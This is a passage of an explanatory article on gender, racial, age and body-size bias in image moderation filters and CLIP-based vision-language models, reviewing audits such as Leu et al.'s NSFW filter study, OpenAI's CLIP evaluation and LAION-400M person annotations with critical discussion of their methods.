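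The platform decides what happens at each score. BuzzFeed News' *Influencers Say Instagram Is Biased Against Plus-Size Bodies* describes a common arrangement, in which the system flags a picture automatically if the score is very high and passes it to a human moderator if the score is only fairly high. Users can also send a picture to a moderator by reporting it. In 2019 most moderation on large platforms still began with such reports, according to *The Rule of Law on Instagram* (Witt, Suzor and Huggins, 2019), which also cites a figure of about 95 million uploads a day to Instagram in 2016. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of those would make about 950,000 errors a day.

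A platform can also leave a picture up but show it to fewer people, which users call "shadowbanning" when the platform doesn't tell them. The Guardian interviewed Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, for *There Is No Standard* (2023). Instagram told her that some of her pictures could stay on her profile but would not appear on its explore page, where people find accounts they don't yet follow. Her business depends entirely on Instagram, and she now covers nipples in her pictures to avoid losing her account.

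### Tests of Microsoft, Google and Amazon tools

For the Guardian investigation, which the Pulitzer Center also published, AI entrepreneur Gianluca Mauro and reporter Hilke Schellmann tested moderation tools that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other businesses. They used hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or undergoing medical tests.

A US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrated a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible raciness score, Microsoft's rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label is easier to defend than Microsoft's, since a medical picture can contain nudity without being sexual. Google's tool rated a photograph of a pregnant belly as very likely to contain racy content, and Microsoft's rated it sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

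Mauro then tested Microsoft's tool on photographs of himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was beside him instead. Because the person stayed the same, the test isolates the effect of the bra. The results suggest that the tool treats a bra as a sign of sexual content whether or not anyone is wearing it, which would raise the scores of many ordinary pictures of women. The test does not show how the tool would score a man and a woman dressed alike.

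The investigation began after Mauro posted a picture of two women in tube tops on LinkedIn in May 2021. The post got 29 views in an hour instead of his usual 1,000 or so. The same text with another picture got 849. In a later trial, a photograph of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and one of two men in underwear got 655. A tool from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, scored the women's picture 96% for raciness and the men's 14%.

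Ordinary variation in a post's audience is unlikely to explain differences that large, but they do not show what caused the drop. LinkedIn said it combined automated techniques, expert review and member reports. It neither confirmed nor denied using Microsoft's raciness score.

A more general weakness is that the journalists picked the photographs, and the article gives scores for only a few of them and no error rates for men and women. Anyone choosing from hundreds of pictures can find some striking pairs, even if the average gap is small. The journalists did test tools from three vendors, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one product explains the results. Schellmann recommends such comparisons to other reporters in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype*.

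Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The article includes no figures to support this. Google replied that it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said its service only labels what it detects and leaves human moderators to decide whether a picture is appropriate. That describes the product fairly, but a moderator who sees the label "explicit nudity" starts the review with the tool's classification in mind.

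Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the people who labelled the training pictures were mostly straight men, who might associate a picture of a man exercising with fitness but a picture of a woman exercising with sex. Labellers from a more conservative culture could produce a similar result. The vendors have not disclosed enough to test either explanation. Raciness has no agreed definition, so more careful labelling would make the scores more consistent but not correct for everyone.

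### Error rates for three open filters

A year later, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, supplied the rates that the newspaper tests lacked, though for different products. They tested three filters that researchers had already used to clean datasets or check generated images:

- NSFW-CNN is a conventional image network that scores five categories, including "porn", "sexy" and "neutral". It flags a picture if the "porn" score is above 0.7.
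- CLIP-classifier is a small network that works on features from an unchanged CLIP model. Its developers trained it on about 242,000 web images, and it also has a threshold of 0.7.
- CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. It compares a picture's CLIP features with those of 17 sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts and flags the picture if any is close enough. Its developers have not disclosed the concepts.

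The test pictures came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of captioned web images, and from COCO. Earlier researchers had labelled the people's perceived gender and skin tone, and Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone had the same label. They treated all the pictures as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table gives false positive rates in per cent.

| Filter and dataset | Women | Men | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
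|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIP-classifier, GCC | 18.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP-distance, GCC | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| NSFW-CNN, COCO | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CLIP-classifier, COCO | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| CLIP-distance, COCO | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

On the web images, CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged women 28 times as often as men. The other filters had much smaller gaps, and CLIP-distance had almost none on COCO. Leu and colleagues also ran the filters on 11,685 pictures without people. CLIP-classifier flagged one, NSFW-CNN 10 and CLIP-distance 131. CLIP-classifier therefore flags almost only pictures of people, and mostly pictures of women.

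Part of the gap on GCC may come from the photographs, because the web has many pictures of women in swimwear or underwear. A filter that scored clothing identically for both sexes would still flag more women in such a collection. On COCO, which has more everyday scenes, CLIP-classifier's gap was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 on GCC. But most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The filters flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity or were otherwise gender-nonconforming.

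All three filters wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people on both datasets. This reverses the pattern in the gender-classification audits and the police face-search test, where error rates were highest for darker-skinned or Black women. Some of the filters' error counts are tiny, though. NSFW-CNN wrongly flagged only one of GCC's 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people.

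The audit did not break down skin tone by gender, so the lighter-skinned group may have contained a larger share of women. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because at CLIP-classifier's rates for women and men on GCC, women would have to make up 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and only 7% of the darker-skinned ones.

A low false positive rate does not always mean better treatment. A filter trained on little pornography showing darker-skinned people might flag them less often whether or not the picture was pornographic. But on Instagram, *Images of Post-Mastectomy Scarring on Instagram* (Witt and Rivera, 2020) found that the odds of an image's removal rose by a factor of 1.21 for each step towards darker skin.

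Only GCC had age labels. The rates below are again percentages.

| Filter | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.2 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-distance | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

People under 30 had more false positives than people aged 30 to 64, except that CLIP-classifier flagged children less often than adults. Many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or wearing only nappies. CLIP-distance also had a higher false-positive rate for the oldest group than for people aged 30 to 64, but that group had only 223 pictures, 13 of which were flagged.

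### What the filters react to

Leu and colleagues made heatmaps to show which parts of a picture raised the score. For the two CLIP-based filters they used RISE, a method that hides random patches of the picture many times and records how the score changes. If the score falls whenever a patch covers the face, the face gets a high value on the heatmap. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which traces the score back through the network to the regions that contributed most.

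CLIP-classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one picture, the filter responded to a woman's face although the man beside her showed far more skin. NSFW-CNN also reacted to women's faces, as well as to hands and people eating. CLIP-distance reacted less to faces and more to objects, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, probably because of its undisclosed list of concepts, some of which may resemble those shapes.

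The maps are consistent with the idea that the filters learned to associate women with pornography, and they suggest that exposed skin is not the full explanation. But they are selected examples, with no count of how often each pattern occurred. A heatmap also shows where a filter responded but not why. In a close-up of someone eating, for example, the mouth, face and bare skin overlap, so the map can't show which of them caused the response. A stronger test would replace only the face, leave the body and clothes unchanged, and measure the change in score over many pictures.

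Leu and colleagues did not measure how much pornography the filters missed, because they found no reliable labelled set of such images and downloading one would have raised ethical problems. Their results therefore can't show whether a filter with few false positives is accurate or just flags very little.

*What counts as harm?*, a July 2026 article in *Big Data & Society*, tested whether commercial image-recognition services could detect violence against women in 100 thumbnails from mainstream pornography. The services missed acts such as strangulation but flagged guns as violent. The article argues that the services treat pornography and violence as mutually exclusive, and blames this on sexist training data, male-centred standards and biased developers.

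The outputs alone are not enough to separate those causes. A service is also limited to the categories its developer built in, and a still image may give little evidence of what is happening. The article starts from the feminist position that misogyny structures pornography, but much narrower definitions of violence would also include strangulation. Together with the false positives, the result suggests that these tools can flag a breast examination as sexual and miss an assault.

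### When a filter cleans a training dataset

A filter that wrongly flags more women also removes more women from any dataset it cleans. The GCC sample had 7,069 pictures of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Deleting everything that CLIP-classifier flagged would leave about 7,020 pictures of men and 3,290 of women, raising the ratio to 2.13. With NSFW-CNN, the ratio would rise only to 1.77.

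LAION released CLIP-classifier alongside its dataset of 5 billion image-text pairs. It did not filter the dataset with CLIP-classifier, but offered it to people who wanted to clean the data after downloading it. RedCaps, another image-text dataset, used NSFW-CNN. A method similar to CLIP-distance filtered LAION-400M, an earlier web dataset of the kind used to train models such as CLIP. Version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion included CLIP-distance as a safety checker, which replaces flagged images with a black square.

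The filters remove some kinds of picture more than others, so they also change what the remaining pictures of women show. If they often remove pictures of women eating or posing, a model trained on the rest will have fewer examples of women doing those things. Leu and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, so the size of any effect on a model's errors is unknown. They still consider filters necessary.

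### Complaints and measurements on body size

Plus-size users have complained for years that platforms remove their pictures while leaving up similar pictures of thinner people. In 2018 Instagram took down a nude photograph that the influencer Katana Fatale had taken in an outdoor shower, although she believed it followed the rules. The singer Lizzo made a similar complaint about a TikTok video of herself in a bikini. BuzzFeed News, which reported these cases, noted that no hard data showed whether platforms flagged plus-size people more often.

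Mathieu Lemay, an AI consultant, told the outlet that developers may have trained their filters on too few pictures of larger bodies. He also suggested that a larger person in a bikini may have more visible skin, which a filter could mistake for nudity. Human moderators may be more inclined to see a larger body as obscene, and hostile users can report the same account repeatedly.

Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that it did not train its technology to remove content based on a person's size. But a filter can treat groups differently without anyone intending it. CLIP-classifier, for example, flagged women's faces although nobody trained it to.

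The best available measurement is evidence against the complaints. Witt and colleagues collected public Instagram images under 14 hashtags, including #curvy, #fitgirl and #stretchmarks, and checked about a month later whether each was still online. They then sorted 4,944 pictures of women by body size, using a scale of ten reference photographs, and left out anything that clearly broke Instagram's rules. A second person independently sorted 410 of the pictures, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely.

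After adjusting for how they had sampled the pictures, the researchers estimated that 24.1% of the images of underweight women had disappeared, compared with 16.9% for the middle group and 11.4% for overweight women. The odds of disappearing were about 2.5 times as high for the underweight group as for the overweight one. The "underweight" label is somewhat misleading, because that group included bodies matching a reference photograph that the original scale classes as average.

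These disappearance rates may reveal little about Instagram's filters, because the researchers could not tell whether Instagram had removed a picture or the user had deleted or archived it. People who post many fitness selfies may tidy their profiles more often. Thin women's pictures may also reach a larger audience and so attract more reports. The analysis did not adjust for hashtag, and different hashtags attract different kinds of account. The study is evidence against the claim that larger women's pictures disappear more often, but it cannot rule out bias among the pictures that Instagram removed.

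No published audit appears to have measured a nudity filter's false positive rate for different body sizes. Such a test would need photos of people of many sizes in the same clothes and poses, since swimwear alone can change the result. Researchers could run it on an open filter without needing a platform's removal records.

### How multimodal models judge body type

Research on body size has since turned to how models judge people by their looks. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) tested six open multimodal language models. The researchers used an image generator to create 500 faces of varied age, gender, ethnicity and body type (thin, normal or obese), then made about 50 altered versions of each, each with one feature changed, such as glasses or clothing.

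For each picture, a model had to choose between two words, such as "competent" and "incompetent" or "wealthy" and "poor". There were 25 such pairs. The researchers asked each question 12 times, varying the wording order and the random seed, and recorded how often the model chose the favourable word.

To measure the effect of body type, they averaged that share within each of the three body-type groups, took the standard deviation across the groups, and averaged the result over the 25 pairs. The average over all six models was 0.069, which is what a model would score on a single pair if it chose the favourable word 50%, 58% and 67% of the time in the three groups. Age had a slightly larger effect (0.075), while ethnicity (0.038) and gender (0.030) had smaller ones.

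Body type made a statistically significant difference in 76% of the word pairs on average, and in 96% for LLaVA-v1.6. The models generally judged people who looked obese less favourably. Business clothing improved their judgements more for obese people (by 0.167) than for thin people (by 0.094), where 1 would mean going from never choosing the favourable word to always choosing it. But the clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the original pictures showed only the head and shoulders, so part of the improvement could come from the framing.

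The body-type result is also less well controlled than the rest of the study. The study varied glasses or makeup on the same face but used different generated faces for thin and obese people. The generator may have given the obese faces other features it associates with obesity, and the models may have reacted to those.

These scores measure a model's judgements rather than its misclassifications, because a face provides no correct answer to whether someone is honest or competent. A forced-choice test also gives the model no option to decline. The study therefore cannot show that a nudity filter flags larger people, but it is a reason to include body type in tests of multimodal models, which developers have begun to use for hiring support and content moderation.

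### A nudity rule that depends on gender

If a platform's rules treat people differently, a filter that applies them perfectly will too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans most pictures of uncovered "female nipples". A filter or moderator enforcing that rule has to decide whether a chest is female. This raises the same problem as the commercial gender classifiers, which had only two categories and so no correct answer for non-binary people.

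*Gender identity and nudity* (2023) comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The case concerned two Instagram posts by a couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. They were raising money for one partner's chest surgery, and the pictures showed bare chests with the nipples covered by tape or hands.

The first post stayed up after an automated check and three user reports, but a reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Automated systems flagged the second post three times. Human reviewers cleared it after the first two flags, and another reviewer removed it after the third. At least two of those flags came from a classifier for adult nudity. The stated reason for both removals was sexual solicitation, apparently because the posts combined breasts with a link to a fundraising page.

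Repeated flags make a wrongful removal more likely even if each reviewer is usually right. If reviewers wrongly remove a harmless post 5% of the time, a harmless post that goes through four independent reviews has an 18.5% chance of being removed. A classifier that keeps flagging the same kind of body can therefore do harm even if only reviewers can remove posts.

After the Board took up the case, Meta admitted both errors and restored the posts. Its internal guidance told moderators to apply the stricter female rules whenever the context was unclear and the person looked female. Other rules depended on whether surgical scars were visible. The Board found the policy unworkable and said it disproportionately restricted women and LGBTQI+ people. It also noted that Meta reversed 21% of the nudity removals that Instagram users appealed between April and June 2022. This figure covers only appealed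 removals, so it is not the overall error rate.

The Board misreported the Instagram study by Witt and colleagues when it said that up to 22% of the removed pictures of women were apparent false positives. In the study's table, 22% is the estimated share of all the rule-abiding pictures that disappeared, including those that users took down themselves.

Mayworm, Albert and Haimson (2024), in *Misgendered During Moderation*, analysed 83 public comments on the case, many by trans people describing removals of their own posts. Because the commenters volunteered, their experiences cannot show how often posts are removed. The commenters mostly agreed that the policy failed trans users, but some wanted Meta to clarify its rules, while others wanted it to stop treating nudity differently by gender.

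The Board's members were divided as well. Some favoured a nudity policy that ignores sex and gender. Others doubted that Meta could then control intimate images shared without consent. Women are the victims in 90% of such cases, according to surveys the Board cited. The Board asked Meta to define clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after assessing how the change would affect human rights.

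## CLIP and the web data it learned from

Two of the three open nudity filters that Leu and colleagues audited use features from CLIP, as do many other tools. How much of CLIP's bias reaches these tools depends partly on how developers use the features. The bias comes at least partly from the pictures and captions that CLIP learned from, and researchers have now labelled enough similar data to measure the link between the data and the bias.

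### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which Radford, Kim and colleagues collected by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for images and another for texts. Both produce feature vectors with the same number of entries, so a program can compute the cosine similarity of an image and a text, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

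Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image, CLIP has to pick out the right caption from all those in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and m is a multiplier that training also adjusts, the loss for image i is:

loss for image i = −log [ exp(m·s_ii) ÷ Σ_j exp(m·s_ij) ]

The fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the right caption. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. Training computes the same loss for each caption, with the images as candidates, then averages all the losses and adjusts both networks to reduce the average. This pulls the features of true pairs together and pushes apart the features of more than a billion false pairings, which is why researchers call the objective contrastive.

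Learning any pattern that helps match pictures with captions reduces CLIP's loss. If captions containing "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, a woman's appearance is useful evidence that the right caption contains "nurse". The objective does not distinguish between what nurses do and who usually appears in pictures of them. The model would learn a link between a group's appearance and crime in the same way.

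OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. The OpenCLIP project has trained similar models on the public LAION datasets, so outsiders can examine both the models and their training data.

### Why the label list changes the errors

In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image with a set of labels, each written as a phrase such as "a photo of a thief", and converts the similarities into probabilities. It uses the same formula as in training, with labels in place of captions. The probabilities always add up to 100%. If the user takes the most probable label, every image gets a label, even if none fits.

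Here is a made-up example for a picture of a young boy, with a multiplier of 100, the maximum that OpenAI allowed in training.

| Label | Similarity | Probability without "child" | Probability with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| thief | 0.21 | 67% | 11% |
| man | 0.20 | 24% | 4% |
| woman | 0.19 | 9% | 2% |
| child | 0.23 | – | 83% |

With three labels, CLIP classifies the boy as a "thief", although that label's similarity to the picture is only slightly higher than that of "man". The multiplier turns a difference of 0.01 in similarity into odds of 2.7 to 1. Adding "child" to the labels corrects the classification, even though the picture and the model stay the same.

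Under this formula, adding a label can lower the probabilities of the existing labels, but it cannot raise any of them or change the odds between two of them. The share of images labelled "thief" can therefore only fall or stay the same as labels are added, so a test with few harmless labels can produce more insulting results than one with many.

### OpenAI's 2021 audit

OpenAI tested this effect on its own model. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced across seven race groups. CLIP could choose from 14 labels for the combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that received a crime-related or non-human label.

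| Group | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as faces from any other racial group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

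The high crime-related rate for white faces probably comes from the label list. In a separate test, CLIP identified the race of white faces correctly only 58.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for all other faces. Captions seldom mention that a person is white, so CLIP may match "white man" only weakly even to a picture of a white man, which makes it more likely to choose "criminal" instead. This explanation fits the non-human labels on Black faces less well, because CLIP usually recognised the race of people who were not white.

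Young people had the most errors of both kinds, so Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list of labels and ran the test again. The share of faces with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 30.3% to 2.3% for children under 3, from 35.0% to 4.3% for those aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19. For every older group it fell by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

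The added label fixed most of the errors on young children, but it did not change CLIP's features, so the errors would return for any user who left the label out. The researchers call the choice of labels "class design" and argue that it matters more for CLIP than for older classifiers, because anyone can make up a category and CLIP will sort images into it.

The threshold for reporting a label also affects how much bias is visible. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP portraits of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. If all 300 labels fitted equally well, each would score 0.33%, so the lower threshold admits labels that score barely above average.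 These labels still differed by gender, which suggests that the stereotypes are present in the model even when a sensible threshold hides them.

### Larger datasets and the label "criminal"

OpenAI's audit covered one version of CLIP and did not examine the training data. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on more web data reduces such errors or makes them worse. It compared 14 OpenCLIP models, some trained on the roughly 400 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, the roughly 2 billion English pairs in LAION-5B.

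The test images came from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits of people who consented, were paid and chose their own race and gender from a short list. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression under standardised lighting. Birhane and colleagues kept OpenAI's seven insulting labels but replaced the 14 ordinary ones with a single label, "human being".

The table gives the percentage of portraits that models labelled "criminal", first for models trained on the smaller dataset and then for those trained on the larger one. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about 150 million parameters, and ViT-L/14 has 428 million. The last number in each name is the width in pixels of the squares the model cuts a picture into.

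| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

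With more data, the large model labelled far more people "criminal", with the greatest increase for Latino and Black men. The two smaller designs mostly improved. The often-repeated claim that more data makes CLIP more likely to call Black men criminals is therefore based on one of the three designs. More consistently, Black men had the highest rate among men in all six columns of figures.

Among Black, Latino and white men, the large model's increase in "criminal" was largely matched by a drop in "suspicious person." For Black men, the probability of "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points and that of "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men the changes were +69 and −75, and for white men +54 and −52. The overall result was worse for white women, because both labels became more likely. "Criminal" rose by 21 points and "suspicious person" by 34, while "human being" fell by 56.

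Non-human labels became less likely with more data, but their scores were already close to zero in the models trained on LAION-400M. No group's score for any of these labels changed by more than about two points. OpenAI's audit had found a 14.4% rate of non-human labels for Black faces, but it tested a different model with different labels and less uniform photographs, so comparing the two studies does not show that the problem has gone away.

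The datasets differed in filtering as well as size. LAION kept an image-caption pair only if an OpenAI CLIP model scored the two as similar enough, and it lowered the cut-off from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which may therefore include more badly matched captions. Birhane and colleagues also mention training settings they could not control, such as batch size and the number of passes through the data.

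### Posed portraits and real use

Few people who sort photographs with CLIP would give it seven insulting labels and only one neutral one. The neutral label, "human being", is also an unusual caption for a portrait. If "man" and "woman" had been options, CLIP would probably have chosen them for many of the photographs it labeled "criminal". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different neutral label, sentence or model could reverse the results. They chose the most standard settings they could, including OpenAI's own labels, and argue that the bias still appeared.

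The portraits may have added to the problem. A front-facing picture of an unsmiling person in a plain T-shirt looks rather like a police booking photograph, and such photographs often have captions about crime on the web. The resemblance could make CLIP more likely to label anyone in the set "criminal".

But everyone had the same labels, clothes and lighting, so the short list and the style of the portraits don't easily explain the differences between groups. The models seem to associate the word "criminal" more closely with some groups' faces than with others'. The percentages exaggerate this gap, because the multiplier can turn a tiny difference in similarity into a different answer. A small but consistent difference could produce rates of 77% for Black men and 29% for Asian men.

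The test is therefore evidence of associations in the models, but it doesn't measure how often working systems call people criminals. The associations would matter most in a tool that looks for crime, such as a photo search for "thief" or a surveillance system with "suspicious person" among its labels. They would matter much less in an app that sorts holiday pictures into beaches and mountains.

### A thousand labels, or none

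A longer list of labels should reduce the problem of forced choice, but only if enough of the labels suit people. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 object categories as labels and added "people" and "face". The images came from Casual Conversations, two sets of videos that Meta commissioned. The second set has 5,567 participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender. The researchers cropped the frames to the face and tested three versions of CLIP as well as BLIP-2.

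A result counted as harmful if most of the model's top five labels came from a list of 18 monkeys and apes plus "pig" and "cockroach". On average, results were harmful for 72.9% of the images of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of the images of people with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The most common harmful labels were primates.

The scoring rule inflates these rates. Few of the labels suit a close-up of a face, so most of the top five labels will often be poor matches. A model could rank "face" first and "people" second, and its answer would still count as harmful if the next three labels were for monkeys, whose faces resemble ours. So 72.9% is not the rate at which CLIP mistakes dark-skinned people for animals. The rule doesn't explain away the gap by skin tone, though, because it was the same for everyone.

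The gender results depended on the model. CLIP ViT-B/32 produced harmful results for 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 produced them for 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men. Face masks greatly reduced these rates in all models, so the nose and mouth probably contribute to the errors. BLIP-2 did better than CLIP on standard vision tests, but its relative gap between darker and lighter skin was about twice as large. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that better general performance does not necessarily reduce such gaps.

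Another approach uses no list of labels. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took one word at a time and retrieved the 100 FairFace images most similar to it. This method ranks the images against each other for a single word, so the result does not depend on other labels. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men.

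Retrieval also forces a choice, because it returns 100 pictures even if none is a good match, and those are the extremes of a very large collection. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compared average similarities over whole groups. In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the average similarity to "terrorist" was 1.05 standard deviations higher for Middle Eastern people than for everyone else. The crime-related word most closely associated with Black people was "felon", at 0.37, and for white people it was "psychopath", at 0.32. The forced-choice tests could not have revealed the much stronger association for Middle Eastern people, because OpenAI's list had no word like "terrorist" and the Chicago portraits had no Middle Eastern group.

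The researchers also tested a version of CLIP that others had adjusted to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four models in the study but the most racial bias. The researchers suggest that correcting one kind of bias can worsen another. But the adjusted model was a ViT-B/16 and the original was a ViT-B/32, so the adjustment may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

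That difference in design can change the results substantially. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used the same retrieval method for 33 healthcare jobs. In all four models, men made up 1% to 10% of the top 100 faces for "nurse" and 88% to 95% for "ambulance driver". But for "dermatologist", men made up 78% with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 24% with its ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained both on the same 400 million pairs, so the training data alone cannot explain the difference. An audit of one CLIP model therefore does not reliably predict the results for another, at least for words without a strong stereotype.

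### Gender gaps in finding objects

How well CLIP recognises an object can also depend on who is in the picture with it. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP and two models that use it: Detic, which detects objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel of an image. They used 25,215 pictures showing either men or women and measured average precision for 408 kinds of object.

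All three models did better on men's pictures for some objects and on women's for others, and the gaps often had the same direction across models. They largely cancelled out when averaged over all objects, so the models would have appeared to treat men and women alike if judged by a single overall score. Many of the gaps matched gender associations in word2vec, a model that learned only from text. Some of the bias may therefore come from language, though pictures on the web could reflect the same stereotypes.

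Such results need checking. For example, the models recognised neckties better with men, but some of the women's pictures labelled "necktie" showed halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, so the models had to find two different things. Part of the gap may therefore come from these labels, and part from average precision, which favours the group whose pictures show more ties.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

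All these tests check a model's answers for bias. To trace bias to the training data, Hamidieh and colleagues counted gendered pronouns in LAION-400M captions. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69% of those containing "nurse" had a female pronoun, and 74% of those containing "CEO" had a male one. But many captions have no pronouns, and few mention race.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* instead labelled the people in the pictures. The researchers had downloaded about 376 million of the image-text pairs in 2022, before more of the links stopped working. The detector YOLO11 drew 276 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million in 107.5 million images. They then trained two classifiers to label perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity.

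About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the boxes.

The researchers next collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the demographics of the people in them with those of the people in the whole dataset.

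| Perceived group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so if a group made up 2% of the whole dataset, a 206% increase would bring it to about 6% of the crime-related images.

The result agrees with the strong association between Middle Eastern men and "terrorist" that Hamidieh and colleagues found in models. It only partly confirms OpenAI's audit, contrary to what the researchers say. In the audit, white and Indian faces had the highest crime-related rates, and Black faces came fourth of seven groups. A difference like this would be expected if the high rate for white faces came from a poor set of alternatives, since counting captions involves no forced choice.

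The figures measure how often groups appear with crime-related words, which is broader than how often captions portray them as criminals. The 63 words include "arrest", "prosecution", "corruption" and "acquittal", so the images could show police officers, lawyers, victims or ministers promising reform. CLIP may still learn to associate these groups with crime, because its contrastive objective rewards any connection between a face and a word in its caption.

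### Labels made by models

People could not have labelled 200 million boxes by hand, so the dataset's labels come from models that may share the biases under study. The team tried to reduce this risk by combining several models. For gender, three multimodal language models labelled 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The team kept a balanced set of 100,000 boxes and used most of them to train the classifier. The three models had agreed on nearly all of these boxes. For race, the team searched captions for country names and other terms linked to each group, then kept only the pictures on which the three models agreed.

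The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out pictures. That overstates its accuracy on ordinary images, because the held-out pictures were also ones on which the models had agreed. It matched the human labels on 95% of Phase, a set of web images, and on 90% of FACET, where the researchers suspect that some of the human labels are wrong.

In the best check, two people labelled gender and race in 648 images, independently of the classifiers. Every disagreement about gender involved the label "mixed" or "unclear"; none was between male and female. On race, the classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and was 0.654 between the two people.

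This supports using the labels for perceived race, but good average agreement can hide errors that affect a particular finding. People and the classifier often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and Middle Eastern people had by far the largest crime-related figure. Random mistakes would mix the groups and shrink that figure, but a systematic mistake could enlarge it. The team found its "Middle Eastern" training pictures through captions, many of which may come from news about the region. If the classifier learned to rely on the look of such news photographs, which the study did not test, it would assign the label more often to pictures with captions about violence.

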